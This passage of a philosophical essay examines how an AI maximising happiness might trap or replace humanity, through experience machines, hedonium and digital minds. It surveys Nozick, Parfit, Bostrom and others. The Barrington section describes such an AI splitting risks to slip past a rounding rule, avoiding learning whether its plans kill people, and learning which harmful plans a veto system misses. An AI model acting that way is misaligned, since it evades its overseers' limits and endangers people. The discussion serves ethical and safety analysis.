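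Agar also worries about people's judgement after the change. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, the aliens who replace people are calm and contented, and say that the change is for the best. Their approval gives the remaining humans no reason to want the same. Posthumans' enthusiasm for being posthuman might be equally unhelpful to someone deciding whether to become one.

Defenders of enhancement can reply that growing up has many of the same features. A five-year-old can't understand what adults see in their work or in each other, and she will lose most of her passion for climbing trees and playing with dolls. Few adults think she would be better off staying five. Agar can answer that adulthood is part of a human life and that adults remember being children, whereas a mind thousands of times larger might have little connection with the person it came from. The strength of his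 argument therefore depends partly on how fast people change and how much of themselves they keep.

If Agar is right, the cellist and her neighbours lose little or nothing by never becoming posthuman. But Mond also sacrifices ordinary human goods, including family love and serious art, and Agar's argument doesn't defend that. It defends the cellist's AI only in part, because the AI also keeps people from making ordinary discoveries that would change nobody's nature. A happiness maximiser might threaten the goods Agar values even more than a posthuman future would. An AI that removed people's capacity for boredom or grief would radically alter human nature, even if it made nobody more intelligent.

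Someone can also agree with Agar about her own life and still object to an AI deciding for all her descendants. She might refuse enhancement because she loves the life she has, as Odysseus refused Calypso's offer of immortality, without wanting a ruler to make everyone refuse. If posthuman lives would be very good for those who lived them, preventing all such lives might also be a loss, though philosophers disagree about whether a world is worse for lacking good lives when no particular person is deprived of one.

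### Pearce's gradients of bliss

The philosopher David Pearce denies that people must choose between lasting happiness and growth, even though they have had to so far because growth unsettles them. His 1995 manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering and replace it with lifelong well-being. In the section *Things Go Wrong* of his essay on Huxley, "Brave New World?" (in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, 2017), he accepts that the transition would be stressful, but says that Huxley relies on "obscure metaphysics" to suggest that engineered universal happiness is inherently wrong. Pearce thinks that such a society would be very unlikely to stand still. He observes that even mildly euphoric people tend to have more ideas and live at a faster pace, and he would not be surprised by a permanent revolution.

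*Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (Pearce, 2019) contrasts turning a person's matter into undifferentiated pleasure with raising her hedonic set-point, the level to which her mood tends to return. Undifferentiated bliss appeals to almost no one, partly because it wouldn't seem to be the person's own. A person with a much higher set-point would intuitively keep most of her values, memories and preferences. Her life would still have better and worse moments, which Pearce calls gradients, but even the worse ones would be wonderful.

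Growth could continue because of the gradients. Suppose a composer's mood now varies between −10 and 10, and a treatment raises every value by 80. After the treatment, a clumsy passage leaves her at 70 and a beautiful one lifts her to 90. The difference is as large as before, so she can still tell which passage to rewrite and have a reason to rewrite it. Mond assumed that people can be happy only if they are content with things as they are. If Pearce is right, they could be extremely happy and still want something better.

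This is a plausible answer to Mond, although nobody knows whether human brains could work this way for a lifetime. Euphoric people may have many ideas, but some also make reckless decisions, and their moods often don't last. In a reply, *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, Charles McCormick worries that only people who could afford such technologies would benefit.

But a happiness maximiser would probably not choose Pearce's design. If the composer spends equal time at every level between 70 and 90, her average is 80. The AI could raise her average to 90 by keeping her at 90 all the time. She might then stop composing, since a clumsy passage would feel as good as a beautiful one, but the AI could feed her and supply any music she needed. It would keep the gradients only if it had no better way to produce happiness.

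Pearce does not have to accept this outcome, because his project does not depend on maximising pleasure. He defends it partly on negative utilitarian grounds, which give priority to reducing suffering, and once nobody suffers, that aim allows the composer's mood to vary. A hedonist who wants as much pleasure as possible has no such reason to stop at 80. This hedonist can say that the composer is better off at 90, and that the unfinished symphony matters only if someone would have enjoyed it.

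## Lives spent in an experience machine

An AI that maximised a composer's happiness could give her the experience of writing a great symphony, hearing an orchestra play it and meeting people whose lives it had changed, while she lay in a tank and wrote nothing. She would feel the pleasures of achievement and friendship, and would believe that she had achieved something and had friends, but she would have lost contact with reality.

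### Nozick's thought experiment

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of such a life in *The Experience Machine* (1974). A person floats in a tank while scientists stimulate her brain through electrodes, so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. While inside, she doesn't know she is in a machine. Everyone else can plug in too, so she doesn't have to stay out to look after them.

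Nozick thinks that most people would refuse to plug in, for three reasons. People want to do certain things, not only experience doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and he doubts that someone who has floated in a tank for years has traits such as bravery, kindness or wit, or their opposites. They also want to be open to a reality deeper than anything people can construct, and the machine confines them to a man-made one.

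Nozick then imagines further machines to fill these gaps. A transformation machine would make people brave or kind, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that they would have produced themselves. He finds these machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". People may want to live their own lives in contact with reality, which no machine can do for them.

In 1989 Nozick returned to the experience machine, this time as a choice for life, and asked what parents would want for their children. Few would wish a daughter a very satisfying life in which critics sneered at her work behind her back, her husband was unfaithful and her children secretly detested her, even if she never found out. She enjoys her marriage because she thinks her husband loves her, but she wants him to actually love her. Nozick added that contact with reality is important whether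 or not people desire it.

### What an AI could supply

A powerful AI could run all three machines at once. For example, it could make a mathematician more patient, prove a theorem in the real world, and give her the experience of having proved it. The proof and her patience would both be real, but she would not have proved the theorem herself.

An AI would also weaken the third of Nozick's original reasons, because it might build worlds far deeper than any human could construct and show the mathematician more than she would ever have seen outside. But she would be wrong about where she was and what she had done, so his later point about contact with reality would still apply.

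A happiness maximiser might prefer experience machines to real life because, in real life, one person's happiness can prevent another's. Only one runner can win a race, and two men may love a woman who loves only one of them. In separate machines, both runners could experience winning and both men could experience marrying her. If these people are truly happy, the machines are an Eden trap, but if happiness requires true beliefs or flourishing, the AI has misunderstood what happiness is.

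The size of the loss also depends on how the AI designs the machines. Nozick considers a machine that gives everybody the same illusion, with their experiences coordinated, and finds it less objectionable but still bad. If people in a shared world could actually talk to each other, they would keep their real friends and be mistaken mainly about their surroundings. In "Friendship Is Optimal", people are not mistaken even about their surroundings, because they know their world is virtual. The loss is greatest for someone who is alone in her world and believes the figures around her are people.

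### The argument against hedonism

Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, compares Nozick's passage to a Rorschach test, because different readers find different arguments in it. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out a strong version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Judged by how it feels from the inside, life in the machine would be much better than life in reality.
2. Even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality.
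3. The best explanation is that reality matters to these people in itself, and not only for the experiences it brings.
4. The best explanation of why it matters in itself to so many people is that contact with reality is good for a person in itself.
5. Hedonism implies that only pleasant experience is good for a person in itself, so hedonism is probably false.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that we can't deduce that everyone should value reality from the fact that most people do, just as we can't deduce that everyone should value wealth because most people do. The argument concerns only what makes a life good for the person living it. It would be much weaker if many people would plug in, or if people refused for some reason other than the value of reality. Philosophers have used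 surveys to test both possibilities.

### What the surveys found

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in his 2010 paper "If you like it, does it matter if it's real?" He told students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all their lives, and asked whether they wanted to leave. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, 13% when told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call such an irrational preference status quo bias.

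Each version went to only 24 students, so the gap between 54% and 50% is one person. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that leaving the machine in De Brigard's story also means losing everyone you know. Smith put a similar question to a more varied group in two countries, and 71% apparently preferred to stay in the machine, compared with 59% in the closest of De Brigard's versions. The reluctance to leave therefore seems real, but bias may not be the cause, since it isn't irrational to stay for the sake of one's friends.

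In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's original story to 79 students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality to the machine. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that the story rules out, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Weijers then wrote a version meant to remove this bias, in which a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without knowing it. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine, and he must choose one or the other for good. Of 77 students, 55% thought he should choose the machine for his own sake.

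Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argues that this 55% may include many people who value reality. Boris's life in the machine is vastly more enjoyable, and a pluralist can think that enough pleasure outweighs contact with reality. De Brigard's results fit this, because far more people chose reality when their real life was in Monaco than when it was in prison. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose the real life. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

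The survey had no option for saying that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a severe flaw. Rowland replies that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two lives, and that only one of the 73 said it made no difference. But if the two lives are equally happy, Boris gives up no happiness by choosing reality, so even someone almost certain of hedonism has a reason to choose it in case hedonism is wrong. The result is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but the weight could be tiny.

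Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the experience machine with two pills. In their study, 29% of people would use the machine, 53% would take a pill that gave them similarly pleasant experiences, and 89% would take a pill that improved their general functioning. Part of the reluctance to use the machine may therefore be a dislike of tanks and electrodes. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the experience pill, unlike the machine, leaves a person's perception of the world intact. Someone who takes it may feel delighted at a funeral, but she knows that she is at a funeral. More people may therefore accept the pill because they want to keep in touch with the world.

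Relationships seem to explain much of people's reluctance to enter an experience machine. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked 140 Americans online about a machine for one person, and 42% said that they should accept a permanent place in it. When he told another 101 people that their family and friends had all entered their own machines and would be out of reach, 68% said that they should accept. Staying out now meant living without the people they loved, and most preferred convincing copies to real strangers. A pluralist can say that the real relationships had made reality worth choosing.

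In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as an explanation and notes that people find meaning and fulfilment in virtual environments such as Second Life. This shows that people can live partly in a simulation without finding it empty, but it shows less about Nozick's machine, because users of Second Life know where they are, meet other people there and can log off.

Together, the studies suggest that people are reluctant to enter the machine for several reasons, including attachment to their present lives and loved ones, distrust of the technology, and some concern for reality itself. The studies don't show exactly how much each reason contributes, because the stories differ in several ways at once. They also record what people say about an imaginary choice. The Niskanen Center's *Choosing the experience machine* suggests that Nozick overestimated people's attachment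 to reality, and argues that their actual choices would be a better measure of that attachment.

Better surveys would still not settle what is valuable. Whether 90% of people would refuse the machine or enter it, they could be wrong about how much contact with reality is worth. Asking experts may not help much either. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence that philosophers are not immune to the biases in ordinary people's answers. Philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the story.

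### The hedonist's case

Hedonists can accept that nearly everyone cares about truth and achievement. They argue that people would care about these things even if only pleasure were good in itself, so caring about them is poor evidence against hedonism.

Much of the explanation is that truth and achievement usually bring happiness. A woman who is wrong about her husband or her bank balance will probably suffer for it in the end, so people learn to dread being deceived even before it harms them. The philosopher Roger Crisp suggests a similar history for achievement. Early humans who hunted well won status and enjoyed it, their neighbours praised success, and people came to regard accomplishment as good apart from the enjoyment. Hedonists have also long observed that people who aim only at pleasure tend to get less of it than people absorbed in their work and their friends. If so, people will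 be happier if they care about these things for their own sake, and hedonists should expect most people to find hedonism hard to believe.

Fear and habit can explain more of people's reluctance to enter the machine. Telling people that the machine never fails does not stop them worrying that it will, just as telling a nervous passenger that flying is safe may not calm her. To show the effect of habit, the psychologist Joshua Greene imagined a reader who wakes in a white room in the year 2659. An attendant explains that the life she remembers is a program she chose forty years ago, and that her friends and projects will all be there if she goes back. Many people who would never enter the machine may want to go back to it.

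Comparing two equally happy lives avoids the fear and the habit, but people may then let moral judgments affect their answers. Crisp asks readers to compare a woman who writes a great novel and makes important discoveries with another who has the same experiences in a machine. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), reply that only the first woman contributes to the world. Readers who rightly admire her life more may mistakenly conclude that it is also better for her.

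So far the hedonist has only cast doubt on the rival goods, and a sceptic could try to do the same to pleasure. Neil Sinhababu answers the sceptic in "The Epistemic Argument for Hedonism". He argues that people disagree so widely about fundamental moral questions that most of their ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable. He makes an exception for introspection, by which people learn what their own experiences are like. Someone looking at a lemon can tell that her experience of yellow is bright, and someone enjoying a warm bath can tell in the same way that her pleasure is good. If introspection is the only reliable source of moral knowledge, pleasure is the only thing anyone can know to be good.

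### The pluralist's reply

Pluralists can question both what introspection shows and how much follows from it. The woman in the bath can tell that her pleasure feels good, but it is a further claim that her pleasure is good in the sense that gives other people a reason to produce more of it. Philosophers disagree about that too, for instance over whether a torturer's pleasure in his work is good at all. Even if introspection does show that pleasure is good, it can't show that nothing else is, because it examines only experiences.

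Sinhababu could reply that nobody should believe in goods they can't reliably detect. This is fair, but it is more a reason to be unsure whether goods other than happiness exist than to be confident that they don't. An AI would need that confidence before removing such goods forever.

People may also be happy because they think they have what they value, rather than value it because it makes them happy. Nozick says that people living under an illusion take pleasure in things because they believe those things are so. Suppose a dying astronomer asks a colleague to check her last theory, knowing that an error would spoil the few weeks she has left. She is risking her happiness to find out whether she was right. She may have acquired her love of truth because truth is usually useful, but that doesn't show that she is wrong to value it, just as arithmetic isn't wrong because people probably acquired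 the ability to do it for its usefulness.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan's case of a deceived businessman makes the appeal to morality less convincing. The man dies happy, believing that his family loved him and his colleagues respected him, when they were all pretending for their own gain. Most people think his life went worse than an equally happy life in which the love was real. Any wrongdoing was the deceivers', but people feel sorry for him. Hedonists can still say that readers are picturing the pain he would have felt if he had found out.

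The hedonist's explanations are strongest against the claim that life in the machine would be terrible, because that claim relies on people's first reactions, which change a great deal with the wording of the story. The explanations are weaker against the more modest claim that two equally happy lives can differ in value when one of them rests on an illusion. If the modest claim is true, it is enough to refute hedonism, but it doesn't establish how large the loss is.

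### When an AI chooses for everyone

In Nozick's story, each person chooses for herself, and in the 1974 version she can reconsider every two years. An AI that maximised happiness would choose for everyone, permanently. One can think a man in constant pain would be wise to enter the machine and still object to an AI putting him there against his will.

A hedonist who wants as much happiness as possible for everyone should usually stay out of an experience machine today, because she can do more good by helping other people. That reason would no longer apply if an AI ran the machines and everyone else was already inside. Hedonism therefore supports plugging in all of humanity much more strongly than it supports plugging in one person.

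Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, comes closest to asking people about this. She described a world in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that provides constant pleasure, without any simulated life, and asked respondents at a Chinese university whether it was a good future that people should want to achieve. Only 5.3% said yes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a question about everyone may prompt moral judgements, whereas hedonism about well-being is only a view about what is good for each person. This is a problem for testing hedonism, but it matters less here because an AI's decision to put everyone in a machine is itself a moral matter. The answers still don't show how people would judge Nozick's machine, which offers a simulated life as well as pleasure.

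An AI could also begin with volunteers. People might then leave reality one after another, like the residents of the town who left to be uploaded. If people behaved as they did in Weijers's online surveys, which is far from certain, 42% would enter at first. Others might then follow their families, but each person would be in a separate machine and would meet only copies of their relatives.

If the pluralists are right and everyone has entered, entering was a mistake that nobody inside will discover, because they all believe their children and work are real. Regular breaks, as in Nozick's first version, would let people learn the truth and leave. But in the student survey, 9% of those who refused the machine said that coming out every two years would be depressing. That would also give a happiness maximiser a reason to abolish the breaks.

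## A universe of minimal happy minds

An AI that put everyone in an experience machine would still have to keep billions of human bodies alive. If its objective were the total amount of pleasant experience in the universe, rather than the happiness of the people who already existed, it could probably do much better by killing them and using the matter and energy to run minds designed for pleasure. The universe would contain more happiness than ever, but human life would be over, along with science, friendship and everything else the objective left out. Aiming at average happiness would not save anyone, because replacing a human with a happier mind also raises the average.

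### Hedonium and super-efficient minds

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström defines hedonium as the configuration of matter that gives the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Nobody knows what it would look like. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI might build huge computers and use them to run computations that have pleasurable experiences. He adds that humans would probably all die, because simulating a human brain is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

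In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being, and they list nine ways in which digital minds might qualify. Several of these concern the resources needed to create and sustain a mind. Software is quick to copy, and a digital mind needs no housing, transport or medicine. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

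Digital minds might also enjoy life more. Human pleasure evolved because it helped people reproduce, so the pleasure of eating is limited by hunger, and boredom spoils anything people repeat too often. Engineers could leave out these limits. Shulman and Bostrom also suspect that human pleasures are weaker than human pains. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever reproducing again, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much, so natural selection favoured agonising burns more strongly than ecstatic meals. An engineered mind might feel pleasures as intense as the pain of the worst torture. If each of the ten digital minds enjoyed life ten times as much as the human, the energy would produce 1,200 times as much happiness.

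These minds might be tiny or enormous. If a mind with a thousand times the hardware felt only a hundred times the pleasure, the AI would get ten times as much pleasure by building a thousand small minds instead. If pleasure grew faster than hardware, the AI would build a few giant minds. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a coincidence if the most efficient size were human size.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates two ideas. A super-beneficiary is supposed to be an individual, but one of the paper's reasons for expecting digital super-beneficiaries is that digital minds could be very numerous, which doesn't make any one of them more efficient at turning resources into happiness. Although the distinction doesn't matter to an AI that adds up happiness, it might matter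 to someone who thinks that one being with an enormous need can have a stronger claim than a human, but that a million small needs cannot add up to such a claim.

The argument also assumes that computers can have experiences. If an AI believed this and was wrong, it would fill the universe with machines that felt nothing, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake. That would be a misconception of happiness rather than an Eden trap.

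Some other theories of well-being would also favour replacing humans. If well-being is getting what one wants, an AI could create minds that want only something trivial, such as for at least fourteen stars to exist. If well-being includes knowledge and friendship, digital minds might have more of these than people do. A universe full of brilliant and affectionate digital minds would still be a disaster for the humans they replaced, but it would keep most of the goods that an Eden trap removes, whereas hedonium would keep only pleasure. Such a universe might even count as apotheosis if those minds were humanity's successors.

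### Whether galaxies of bliss would be a tragedy

In *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine galaxies covered with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, all feeling as much of it as possible forever. They say this would probably be "an incomprehensible tragedy" compared with the more complex, diverse and happy future that could have existed. They mainly fear a universe in which nobody feels anything, because they put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy consciousness lower still.

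Yudkowsky and Soares give little argument for calling the blissful galaxies a tragedy. They say they would prefer people who care about one another, live full lives and do not repeat the same things endlessly. They also point out that a superintelligence would probably not get bored with the blissful galaxies, but this only shows that the galaxies might last. Otherwise they rely on readers to agree that such a universe would be a wasteland.

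Relying on an intuition is not a fatal weakness, because every view about what is good has to start from some intuitions. But this one may be unreliable. Readers tend to picture the galaxies from outside, as the same thing repeated, and nobody in that universe would see them that way. Each tiny mind would experience only its own bliss, without boredom or loneliness. A hedonist can say that readers are imagining how they themselves would feel looking at that universe.

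People may also dislike this universe because its minds are copies. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy of a mind may be another instance of the same person rather than a new one. If running the same experience a second time adds no value, galaxies of identical minds contain hardly more value than a single mind, and a hedonist could agree that they are a waste. But a maximiser that counted value this way would make every mind slightly different. Most people who dislike the original universe would probably dislike this one nearly as much, so they need a reason other than duplication.

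### Parfit on muzak and potatoes

The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested such a reason while writing about a different problem. *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit 2004, first published in 1986) compares a world of ten billion people with excellent lives to a much larger world of people whose lives are barely worth living. The people in the larger world never suffer, but the only good things they have are "muzak and potatoes". If an excellent life scores 100 and a barely good one scores 1, the second world has more total happiness once its population passes a trillion. Parfit likens this world to a vast heap of milk bottles with one drop in each, which together may hold more milk than a few full bottles.

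Parfit calls the claim that some such larger world would be better the Repugnant Conclusion. It follows from the view that a greater total of happiness is always better, but most people find it very hard to accept. Some philosophers think this is because nobody can properly imagine how much happiness so many lives could contain. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit replies that we don't need to imagine the number to understand the belief that no number would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares could give the same reply about the galaxies.

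Parfit also considers a choice within one life, between a hundred years of ecstasy and living forever on muzak and potatoes. Each day of the endless life has a little value, so its total eventually exceeds that of any finite life, but he would still choose the century. Hedonium could offer ecstasy for as long as the universe can support it, so this preference does not count against hedonium. To object to hedonium, Parfit needs to say that something besides the amount and intensity of pleasure makes a life good.

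By the best things in life, Parfit means the best creative work, the best experiences of beauty, the best relationships, and whatever else does most to make life worth living. On the view he calls perfectionism, a change that destroys one of these things makes the world worse even if it greatly benefits the people affected overall. His example is a series of worlds that lose Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice and then Verona. At each step, the best-off people lose a little and an equally large group of worse-off people gain much more, until only muzak and potatoes remain. Parfit thinks we should refuse the first step, the loss of Mozart.

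Parfit raises two objections to the view and admits that it sometimes seems crazy to him. One objection is that perfectionists might rank great art above relieving great suffering, which he thinks would be wrong. He sets this problem aside because nobody in his imagined worlds suffers greatly. But the problem applies when hedonium is compared with a human civilisation lasting billions of years, which would presumably include some people in terrible pain, while hedonium would include none.

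The other objection is that good things differ in quality by small steps. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, someone else is nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak. If enough of the slightly worse music can always make up for losing the slightly better, a long enough series of fair trades leads from Mozart to muzak. Parfit seems able to stop the series only by picking a point at which no amount of the slightly worse music is enough, and any such point looks arbitrary.

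In 2016 Parfit answered that the values of very different things can be compared only imprecisely. A career as a fairly successful writer might be no worse than a career as a doctor, which might be no worse than a career as a slightly more successful writer. Yet the first writing career is worse than the second. Similarly, each world in the series might be no worse than the one before, although the last is much worse than the first. He can then hold that no number of lives with only a newborn baby's pleasures could be as good as many people living the best adult lives, without naming an age at which lives become good enough.

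Suppose that in one world a million people are at level 101 and a trillion are at 95, and in another all of them are at 99. In the second world, a few people have slightly less, vastly more people have more, and everyone is equal. To keep this answer, Parfit has to deny that the second world is better, because otherwise similar steps lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. He grants that the denial is not plausible in itself, but finds it easier to accept than the conclusion.

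Other philosophers think the conclusion is less repugnant than it sounds. Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that some versions of it do not seem repugnant. Venkatesh (2020), in *Repugnance and Perfection*, describes several kinds of barely good life that include the best things. One person has a wonderful life followed by years of misery, like the biblical Job before God restored his fortunes. Another has the same art, friends and achievements as the happiest people, but also a constant pain that cancels out most of the enjoyment. If perfectionists care about the best things in life, their view rules out a huge population of barely good lives only when those lives are drab.

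This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion altogether, but it does not help the case for hedonium. Minimal minds have no art, friends or achievements, so a universe of hedonium is drab in the relevant sense, however intense its pleasures are. Parfit's view therefore supplies the argument against hedonium that Yudkowsky and Soares did not make. A hedonist can still reject Parfit's starting point, since she thinks Mozart's music is good only because people enjoy it.

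### Bostrom's one-galaxy proposal

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to do whatever is morally right. He supposes that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so that an act is right only if no other possible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI would then have to turn everything it could reach into hedonium. Bostrom proposes a compromise in which it converts almost all of the accessible universe but leaves a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, where humans could build civilisations lasting billions of years and develop into posthumans.

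Bostrom does not give a percentage for the good lost by setting aside one galaxy, but says that the AI could do nearly as much good "in fractional terms", because a hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure. One galaxy is about a billionth of one per cent of that. Bostrom is inclined to prefer this option. He admits that it means not always putting morality first, but thinks it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

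Häggström (2014) disagrees in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. He imagines Bostrom finishing the programming that determines which of the two universes will exist. The other galaxies will be full of hedonium either way, so the choice affects only the Milky Way. Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, which on the utilitarian view would be far worse than all other wrongs ever committed on Earth combined. Häggström thinks that excusing this because the lost fraction is small may be like excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive.

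If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, Häggström is right. Fractions would matter only if each extra galaxy of happiness were worth less than the one before, so that the last one added almost nothing. Parfit considers views of this kind and rejects them, because nobody would say the same about suffering. A galaxy of tortured beings would be just as bad however many others there were. Still, Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the Milky Way, and says he might even be seduced by the argument about fractions.

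Parfit's perfectionism could justify the preserve without appealing to fractions. If the worst thing about hedonium is that the best things in life disappear from the universe, one galaxy in which people still write music and love one another would prevent that loss. A perfectionist might therefore think that keeping the Milky Way is right, whereas Bostrom describes it as a departure from what is right. She would still have to decide how large a preserve is enough. Humans have needed only one planet to create their best music so far, but posthumans might create better things if they had more room.

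Shulman and Bostrom suggest a more generous division, in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Of a hundred billion galaxies, humans would get ten million. Someone who cares only about total well-being would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom guess that ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as good as having everything themselves, because they would be so rich. They defend the split partly as a hedge against moral error, and partly because it could reduce conflict between humans and digital minds.

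Such a bargain might be hard to keep, since digital minds would greatly outnumber humans and think much faster. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to protect the human share. They ask whether this would be fair to those minds, just as people would question a plan to engineer children who supported their parents' privileges.

Not everyone sees the division as a sacrifice. A post on Pearce's website, HedWeb, describes a scenario in which intelligent beings live in our region of the universe, surrounded by a "sea of hedonium". According to the post, classical utilitarians may be obliged to create the hedonium, but most people who want to reduce suffering or satisfy existing preferences would not care whether it existed. People who do not value hedonium could agree to it in exchange for something they wanted more, if they had no other use for the galaxies.

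### What is best for humanity and what is best for the universe

In his 2021 paper, Häggström distinguishes two ways in which hedonistic utilitarianism could lead to human extinction. In one, any sufficiently intelligent being would discover the true morality and feel compelled to act on it. If that morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, building a superintelligence would cause humanity's extinction whatever goals its makers gave it. Häggström is sceptical because this scenario requires morality to be objective, discoverable and irresistible.

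If hedonistic utilitarianism is true but an AI would not automatically follow it, its builders must choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe. If they chose humanity, they would give the AI goals that protect people, and a vast amount of possible happiness would never exist. If they chose the universe, they would knowingly kill everyone, including themselves.

One way to avoid this dilemma is to deny that anyone has a duty to create happy beings. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, the minds that an AI never creates lose nothing, so the AI has no reason to kill anyone for their sake. But the strict version also implies that people today have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and most people reject that. A milder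 version gives existing people extra weight but still counts everyone else. That might justify a preserve for humans, but not always giving them the whole universe.

Bostrom later suggested, in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), that focusing exclusively on the welfare of humans and other creatures from Earth may be "objectionable and unwise", and compared it to one person's selfishness. This does not commit him to replacing humanity, since a person can stop being selfish without giving away everything they have.

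### Fixed prohibitions on replacing people

The builders could forbid the AI to kill people, however much good it would do, without settling what is best. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, considers resources that could make either a hundred humans happy or a million super-beneficiaries ten times as happy. An AI that maximised well-being would replace the humans, because the super-beneficiaries would have 100,000 times as much well-being in total. Barrington argues that a small number of engineers have no right to build technology that would do this, even if the AI is correct about the value. We do not let elected officials do whatever they think will produce the most good, and an AI that affects all of humanity should also have limits.

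He adds that even a hedonist can accept a prohibition on killing innocent people, as a guard against an AI having the wrong goals. If an AI wants to kill millions of them, it is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to have discovered that killing them is for the best.

The builders might instead try to make the AI believe that humans are worth more than any number of super-beneficiaries. Barrington thinks this would fail if the belief is false. The AI might find evidence against it and give it up. If the builders made the belief unshakeable, the AI might look for an explanation for it, conclude that human DNA is what matters, and replace everyone with unconscious creatures that have human DNA. An AI with a prohibition can believe the truth about value and still refuse to act on it.

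In Barrington's model, the AI first compares how well each possible act respects its duties, and considers value only to break ties. Almost anything could kill someone, so a ban on all risk would stop the AI from driving to a supermarket. He therefore has the AI multiply the badness of violating a duty by the probability of doing so, then round the result. Suppose killing one person counts as −1 and the AI rounds to the nearest tenth. A 4% risk of killing someone comes to −0.04, which rounds to zero, so the AI may take the risk if it has a good enough reason. An 8% risk rounds to −0.1, so it still counts against the act. A one-in-a-million risk of killing a billion people comes to −1,000 and remains forbidden if a safer option exists.

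Because a happiness maximiser could fill galaxies with pleasure, it would take every risk that this rule rounded to zero, and it might split one large risk into many small ones to get around the rule. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the AI uses up its allowance of risk, but somebody would still have to choose the allowance.

Rounding can also produce odd choices. In Barrington's example, Ronnie points a revolver with a hundred chambers at Amber. One chamber is loaded, but he doesn't know which. If it is the first, pulling the trigger kills her but saves many other people. Otherwise, it only frightens her. Ronnie would refuse to pull the trigger if he knew the first chamber was loaded, because he must not kill, or if he knew it was empty, because he would frighten her for nothing. But while he is unsure, the 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, so he should pull the trigger to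 give the others a chance.

Barrington argues that this is not irrational for someone who accepts absolute duties. But it gives Ronnie a reason not to check the chamber, since either answer would stop him. An AI with similar rules might avoid finding out whether its plans would kill people.

Training would also be difficult. The builders would have to penalise the AI for taking a forbidden risk, such as giving a patient a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing him, even when it turned out well. Barrington also suggests training one system to propose plans and another to veto the dangerous ones. The first system would learn to stop proposing plans that the second always rejects, but it might also learn which harmful plans the second fails to detect.

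The prohibition must also cover everything the builders want to prevent. Barrington warns that an AI forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they killed themselves. A happiness maximiser could instead give everyone a delightful life and persuade them not to have children. Humanity would die out within about a century without the AI killing anyone. The builders could add a rule that humanity must survive, but the AI could satisfy it by keeping a few thousand contented people in experience machines and turning everything else into hedonium.

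## Whether these outcomes are existential catastrophes

If an AI replaced everyone with hedonium, humans would be extinct, and most people would call that an existential catastrophe. Worlds in which happy people survive are harder to classify, because philosophers have defined existential catastrophe in several ways, and some of these worlds qualify under one definition but not another.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

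Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal loss that its owner can endure, while a genocide is a local loss that the victims cannot recover from. Existential risks threaten humanity as a whole with an outcome it cannot recover from. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom divides existential risks into four categories:

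- Bang: intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster.
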